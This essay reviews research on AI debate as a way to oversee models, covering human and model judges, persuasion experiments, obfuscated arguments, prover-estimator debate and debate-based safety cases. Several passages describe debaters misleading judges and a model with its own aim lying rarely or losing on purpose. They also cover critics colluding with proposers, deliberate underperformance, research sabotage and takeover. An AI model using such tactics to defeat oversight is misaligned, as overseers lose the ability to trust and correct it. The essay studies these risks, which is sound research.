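Some of the researchers who measured debaters' beliefs in 2025 studied judges' beliefs the next year. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and planets around other stars. Each person first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half got it wrong. Participants then chose between a true and a false claim on a narrower point, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

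Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three speeches of up to 100 words each. In the debate about supersonic flight, the true claim was that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false claim was that the government had only funded research and then given up. The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers, while the dishonest one argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This argument works only on a judge who already doubts that such aircraft existed.

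| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The overall gain from debate was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028), but it comes from only 92 people. Consultancy, tested on 80 people, did not improve accuracy, although it raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than these results suggest, because judges in the debate group happened to start ten points lower, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance with groups this small.

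Among the 45 people in the debate group who held the false general belief, the number who chose the right claim rose from 9 to 20. The increase was not significant after correction (p = 0.163), and their final accuracy of 44% was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

The dishonest debater was also fairly weak. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently with the general belief behind its claim, so the dishonest one had to deny that supersonic airliners had ever really worked. A dishonest debater free to choose its argument could have accepted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed, so they couldn't deliberately exploit those beliefs.

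### Which judges an opponent helps

The published figures from both experiments can be used to calculate how often judges changed their minds when their first answer to the specific question was right and when it was wrong.

| Experiment | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Science, debate | 35% | 11% |
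| Science, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy in both experiments came entirely from judges who started with the correct answer. They were much less likely to abandon it when an opponent was present. Judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it no more often in debate than in consultancy.

The consultancy figures combine sessions with honest and dishonest consultants, who had very different effects. In the COVID-19 sessions, judges who began wrong ended up right 75% of the time with an honest consultant and 19% of the time with a dishonest one who supported their mistake. With debate, they ended up right 45% of the time, more than double the rate with a dishonest consultant but 30 points below the rate with an honest one. On these numbers, consultancy would correct more false beliefs than debate if the consultant told the truth more than about 46% of the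 time.

Neither experiment used debaters trained to win. Training might teach a debater which misconceptions are common among its judges, or make it better at talking people out of correct answers, which would threaten debate's one clear benefit here.

### Model judges with and without assigned beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 views of their human judges and had it judge debates in character. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about the character and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a character, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. But playing a character didn't make it agree with the human judge more often. After debates, they agreed 66% of the time when it was in character and 68% when it wasn't. Its higher accuracy must therefore come from something other than faithfully imitating people's beliefs.

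The models in the science experiment already had many of the facts, so a debate gave them less new information. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues created judges with false beliefs by writing the beliefs into the models' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results provide little evidence about stubborn beliefs. They instructed each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and the models may have resolved that conflict differently.

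### Panels of judges

One way to reduce the effect of a judge's mistakes is to use several judges. If three judges are each right with probability q and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right with probability

3q² − 2q³.

If three judges each independently have a probability q of being right, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time when q is 0.6 but only 35% when q is 0.4. Voting therefore makes judges more accurate when they are usually right, but less accurate when most of them share a false belief.

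Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people (p = 0.028 for both increases). After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority vote, so its advantage is very uncertain. In groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the weighted vote was still right only 44.4% of the time.

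In another experiment, groups of two to four people discussed a debate for 3 to 10 minutes after reading it. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The researchers also set up panels of three or seven models in which one side had a majority of one. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often judges in the minority switched sides during discussion.

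| Panel | Minority was right | Minority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, even though they had reported more confidence. The varied panels reversed this pattern, but the difference between uniform and varied panels was significant only with seven judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the incorrect views may have been more persuasive, or that models told to hold a false belief committed to it more strongly. The varied panels mixed different models and personas, so it isn't clear which helped. It also isn't clear that people would behave the same way.

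### Persuasion with no opponent

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a single persuader on a much larger sample of 3,996 Americans across four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false.

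In three of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, and the two effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.23). The standard version gave similar results. Of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 moved people slightly more toward the theories than away from them, and Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it. The true side produced more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

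When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points and lowered belief about as well as it did without the instruction. But accurate claims can mislead too. In conversations without that instruction, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10 to 12 points. Checking a debater's quotations, as the reading experiments did, would not stop a debater from misleading judges with accurate claims.

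Consultancy did not improve accuracy on average, which is consistent with an adviser being equally persuasive on both sides when a coin flip picks its side. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points on COVID-19 and 16 on science, whereas accuracy would have stayed the same if two such advisers had cancelled each other out. This is some evidence that debate favors the truth even when a single adviser does not, though the models, topics and participants all differed.

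The closest Costello and colleagues came to a debate was a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims from the first. In their first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the researchers had already told participants that the first model had misled them, whereas the judge in a debate has to work out which side to believe when each may accuse the other of lying.

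## Arguments no judge can check and dishonesty nobody assigned

The honest debaters described so far could usually point to something specific, such as a passage in a story, a faulty step in a calculation or the passengers on Concorde. Debate is harder when the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

### A flaw that neither side can locate

Beth Barnes ran into this problem at OpenAI while testing debate with people, and described it in a 2020 post, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. Geoffrey Irving, who had hired Barnes, retold the story in a June 2026 podcast interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen them. Barnes fixed several flaws in the game, then got stuck on one. A debater could win with a complicated false argument made of plausible parts.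 The honest debater suspected a mistake, but neither debater knew where it was.

Suppose a dishonest debater's argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and each looks right on its own. There is time to examine only one step. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from solving the problem another way, but can only guess which step to challenge. The guess is right 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge sees the challenge fail, just as it would if the whole argument were sound.

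Judging the steps one by one doesn't help either, because each is 99% likely to be true. If errors in the 100 steps were independent, the argument would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being right. Here the chance is zero, but a judge can't tell that from any single step.

The honest debater can say that an obfuscated argument has a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts this complaint, a dishonest debater can defeat any long argument, but ignoring it lets obfuscated arguments succeed.

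The prime-counting game of 2018 avoided the problem by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always tell which half of the range had a false count. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen without that assumption. Let x be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test tells both debaters that x isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime, splits the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. She can do this without knowing the factors, but to catch her, Bob has to pick an interval that contains one, which amounts to factoring x.

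Obfuscation is difficult in debates about short stories because a debater can reread the whole text, and a wrong answer usually conflicts with a particular passage. It is easier in competition mathematics, where a critic may know that an answer is wrong before finding the bad step. But the solutions are fairly short, and a critic that has solved the problem can compare its own working with the proposer's. The MATS experiment did produce the reverse of obfuscation, a critic that complained that correct solutions fell short of a proof.

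Today's models may also be too weak to obfuscate well. In the interview, Irving said that their adversarial reasoning fails after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours. Irving also wrote in an online comment that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The lack of obfuscated arguments in the results since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that stronger debaters won't use them.

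### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In 2024, some of the same researchers had proposed making debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large change to a program, debaters would have to document why every piece works. This would stop them from hiding flaws, but it would also remove debate's main attraction, which is that a judge needs to look at only a small part of the argument.

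Prover-estimator debate keeps the short path through a long argument. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, never has to find a flaw and only says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw using Bob's probability comes out "true" or "false", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
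2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then offers a set of subclaims that would settle the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their errors go together.
4. A second random draw, from these new probabilities, marks each subclaim true or false. The marks determine whether the claim holds, and Alice wins or loses points depending on whether she named the right direction in step 2.
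5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and that verdict replaces the draw.

Alice's reward in each round after the opening is

rᵏ · s · (z − p).

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and z is 1 if the claim holds in the draw and 0 if it doesn't. The direction s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The round number k counts down to zero and r is less than one, so later rounds are worth more. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If he lies in the early rounds, an honest Alice can win back more than she lost once he tells the truth or a person steps in.

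In the 100-step example, Bob can give the whole argument a probability of zero and say that exactly one step is false, with every step equally likely to be the one. That makes each step 99% likely. Every draw contains a false step, so the argument always fails, as Bob said it would. Alice can pick a step and call 99% too low. If she doesn't know where the flaw is, her average gain, before the weighting by rᵏ, is

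0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Bob has beaten the argument without finding its flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do something similar against any strategy Alice uses, with somewhat more computation than she needs. They construct his strategy by querying hers many times and correcting his probabilities wherever she could tell them from the true ones.

Bob's computation grows in proportion to q·2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round, so Alice can't realistically offer 100 steps at once. If she splits the argument in half each round, q is 2, the factor is only 128, and seven rounds are enough to get from 100 steps to one.

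### The price is stability

Bob's method also works against some true arguments. Suppose all 100 steps are correct and Alice knows it. Bob can still insist that one of them is false. Whichever step she picks, his 99% is only one percentage point too low, so she gains 0.01, hardly more than the liar did.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest prover only when the argument is stable. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The 100-step chain has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

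An argument from many separate pieces of evidence does better. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. About 15 of the 60, a quarter of them, would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is about 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Similarly, a model defending its code could supply many overlapping tests, so no single test has to be conclusive.

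If the only breakdowns Alice can find are unstable, she loses even when she is right, because nothing in the game distinguishes her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend on a precise combination of vague judgments. That seems right for medical evidence. The rule is a bigger drawback for a proof or a detailed plan, where one bad step can ruin everything.

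Stability is also a matter of degree. With d rounds of splitting, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, while a prover that is always wrong earns at most a small margin η on average against a good enough estimator. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the honest reward is 1/256, and η must be well below that to tell the two provers apart. Bob's computation grows with 1/η², so each further round multiplies it by roughly 16.

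The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Irving explains that mathematicians can re-encode a problem so that there is always plenty of independent evidence about it. This could provide stability automatically, but debaters might be unable to answer the re-encoded questions, so the theorem needs this condition too.

The original preprint defined the stability condition in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version instead uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

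### An attempt to train it

The theorem describes an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, but training may never reach it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried such training on QuALITY questions, with separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the prover and the estimator. Both could read the story. The prover had to break down the claim that a particular answer was correct, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge.

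The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to those models' verdicts. Reinforcement learning updated the prover after every fifth batch, so it received only about 20 updates in a run of 100 batches.

Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero while its behavior barely changed from the starting model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a published debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

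Guan and Hou call the failure structural, not merely a matter of scale. They argue that incentives that work at equilibrium don't reliably give a model something it can learn from. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations, and these seem enough to explain the failure. Training the eight-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days. Size alone may not be the obstacle, since the debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained was no larger than the biggest of these models. But that debater had first learned to imitate debate speeches, and it didn't have to break claims into parts.

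The abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that hardly changed. The experiment shows that the game is difficult to train at this scale. But Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so it doesn't test whether prover-estimator debate stops obfuscated arguments. They suggest getting reliable verdicts first, then training the estimator on its own, and trying deliberately obfuscated arguments only once both players are learning.

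### A liar with its own reasons

A debater assigned to argue for a false answer has no need to hide anything after the debate. A model with a lasting aim of its own might tell the truth in almost every debate and lie only in the few that matter to that aim. If it lied once in 10,000 answers, average accuracy would fall by 0.01 percentage points. It might even lose debates on purpose. In self-play, the critic has the same weights as the proposer, so it might share the aim and not point out the lie.

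Training can also remove an instruction more easily than an aim. The proposer that Kenton and colleagues told to give wrong answers stopped obeying because correct ones earned more reward. An aim stored in the model's weights might survive the same training, because a model that understood its situation could give correct answers for the reward. It would look the same from the outside as the proposer that stopped obeying, but training would put little pressure on its aim to change.

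The clearest case of dishonesty that nobody assigned is the DeepMind critic that stopped conceding despite its "Honest Broker" prompt. But it may have believed many of its objections, and nothing suggests that it had any goal beyond winning the debate. Models that had learned to deceive for their own ends might also lie more skilfully than the honesty-trained models, which lied badly when told to.

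Irving is less sure that the source of the dishonesty matters. When 80,000 Hours asked whether a dangerous model would have bad goals or just be playing a villain, Irving didn't know how to define the difference and thought a takeover would be about equally bad either way.

The interviewer also asked Irving about an argument by Rohin Shah, who worked on the DeepMind debate experiment. Shah argues that developers will mostly train models on tasks that last a week or at most a month, which is too short for a model to benefit from taking over the world, so models won't learn to attempt it. Irving replied that this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A model that can do a week's work well, and correct its mistakes as it goes, could carry out a plan lasting years. Short training sessions for debate therefore don't by themselves rule out long-term aims.

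### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a safety case would need if a developer relied on debate training. They begin with outer alignment, which means that training rewards the behavior people want. Their argument for outer alignment requires a debate game that works, guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Experiments have tested some of these four premises much more than others.

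Researchers have paid the most attention to the debate game itself. It worked in the DeepMind runs only with a word limit, and the MATS critic corrupted its judge.

Exploration matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries. A model that never tried an honest answer on some topic could avoid learning to give one. Brown and colleagues told debaters to underperform on health questions, and those debaters recovered slowly, which hints at the difficulty, though they were following a prompt. Nobody has shown that debate training makes models explore enough to rule out deliberate avoidance.

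Work on obfuscated arguments has produced a theorem with a demanding condition and one training run that didn't get far enough to test it. Researchers have studied human input more directly, and it is worrying that many judges kept their false beliefs after a debate.

Even if all four premises held, a model might behave well in training for reasons of its own and stop later. The safety case relies on continued training during deployment to keep the model honest and covers only settings where no single mistake is disastrous. Hilton and colleagues consider an AI agent that could sabotage research inside an AI company. In November 2026, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues found in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate gave a judge little or no help in spotting sabotaged research.

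### Yudkowsky and Irving on how far oversight can reach

In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to build superhuman AI, at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they first took turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and each held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky expected aligning superhuman systems to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight at length.

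Irving's disagreement can't come from confidence in weak judges, because in the 80,000 Hours interview two months earlier, Irving said that obfuscated arguments had no good solution and that none of the oversight methods in use would definitely work at scale. Irving compared a weak source of reward to a weak opponent at Go. A program that trains only to beat one fixed opponent learns moves that work on that opponent but loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a strong amateur, had noticed the same problem after playing too many games against beginners. The DeepMind proposer that trained without a critic went wrong in much the same way.

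Irving also doubted that good behavior would carry over to new situations. At DeepMind, Irving had worked on Sparrow, a model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team trained it on some poetry, it would readily write racist poems. Honesty learned in debates about mathematics could likewise fail to carry over to other subjects.

Irving hopes for a better training method and enough time to use it. If a model is close enough to good behavior when it surpasses human ability, its own help with supervision might keep improving its behavior. The methods that work may be two to ten times slower than the ones that don't. Companies racing each other would be reluctant to accept that, so Irving wants governments to help slow them down. The dispute with Yudkowsky is therefore at least partly about institutions.

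Prover-estimator debate provides a narrower, technical case for weak judges. The human judge can be far less able than either debater because they have to settle only the last, simplest claim. This works only if the prover can take a stable route from a hard question to claims that simple, and nobody knows how many important questions have such a route.
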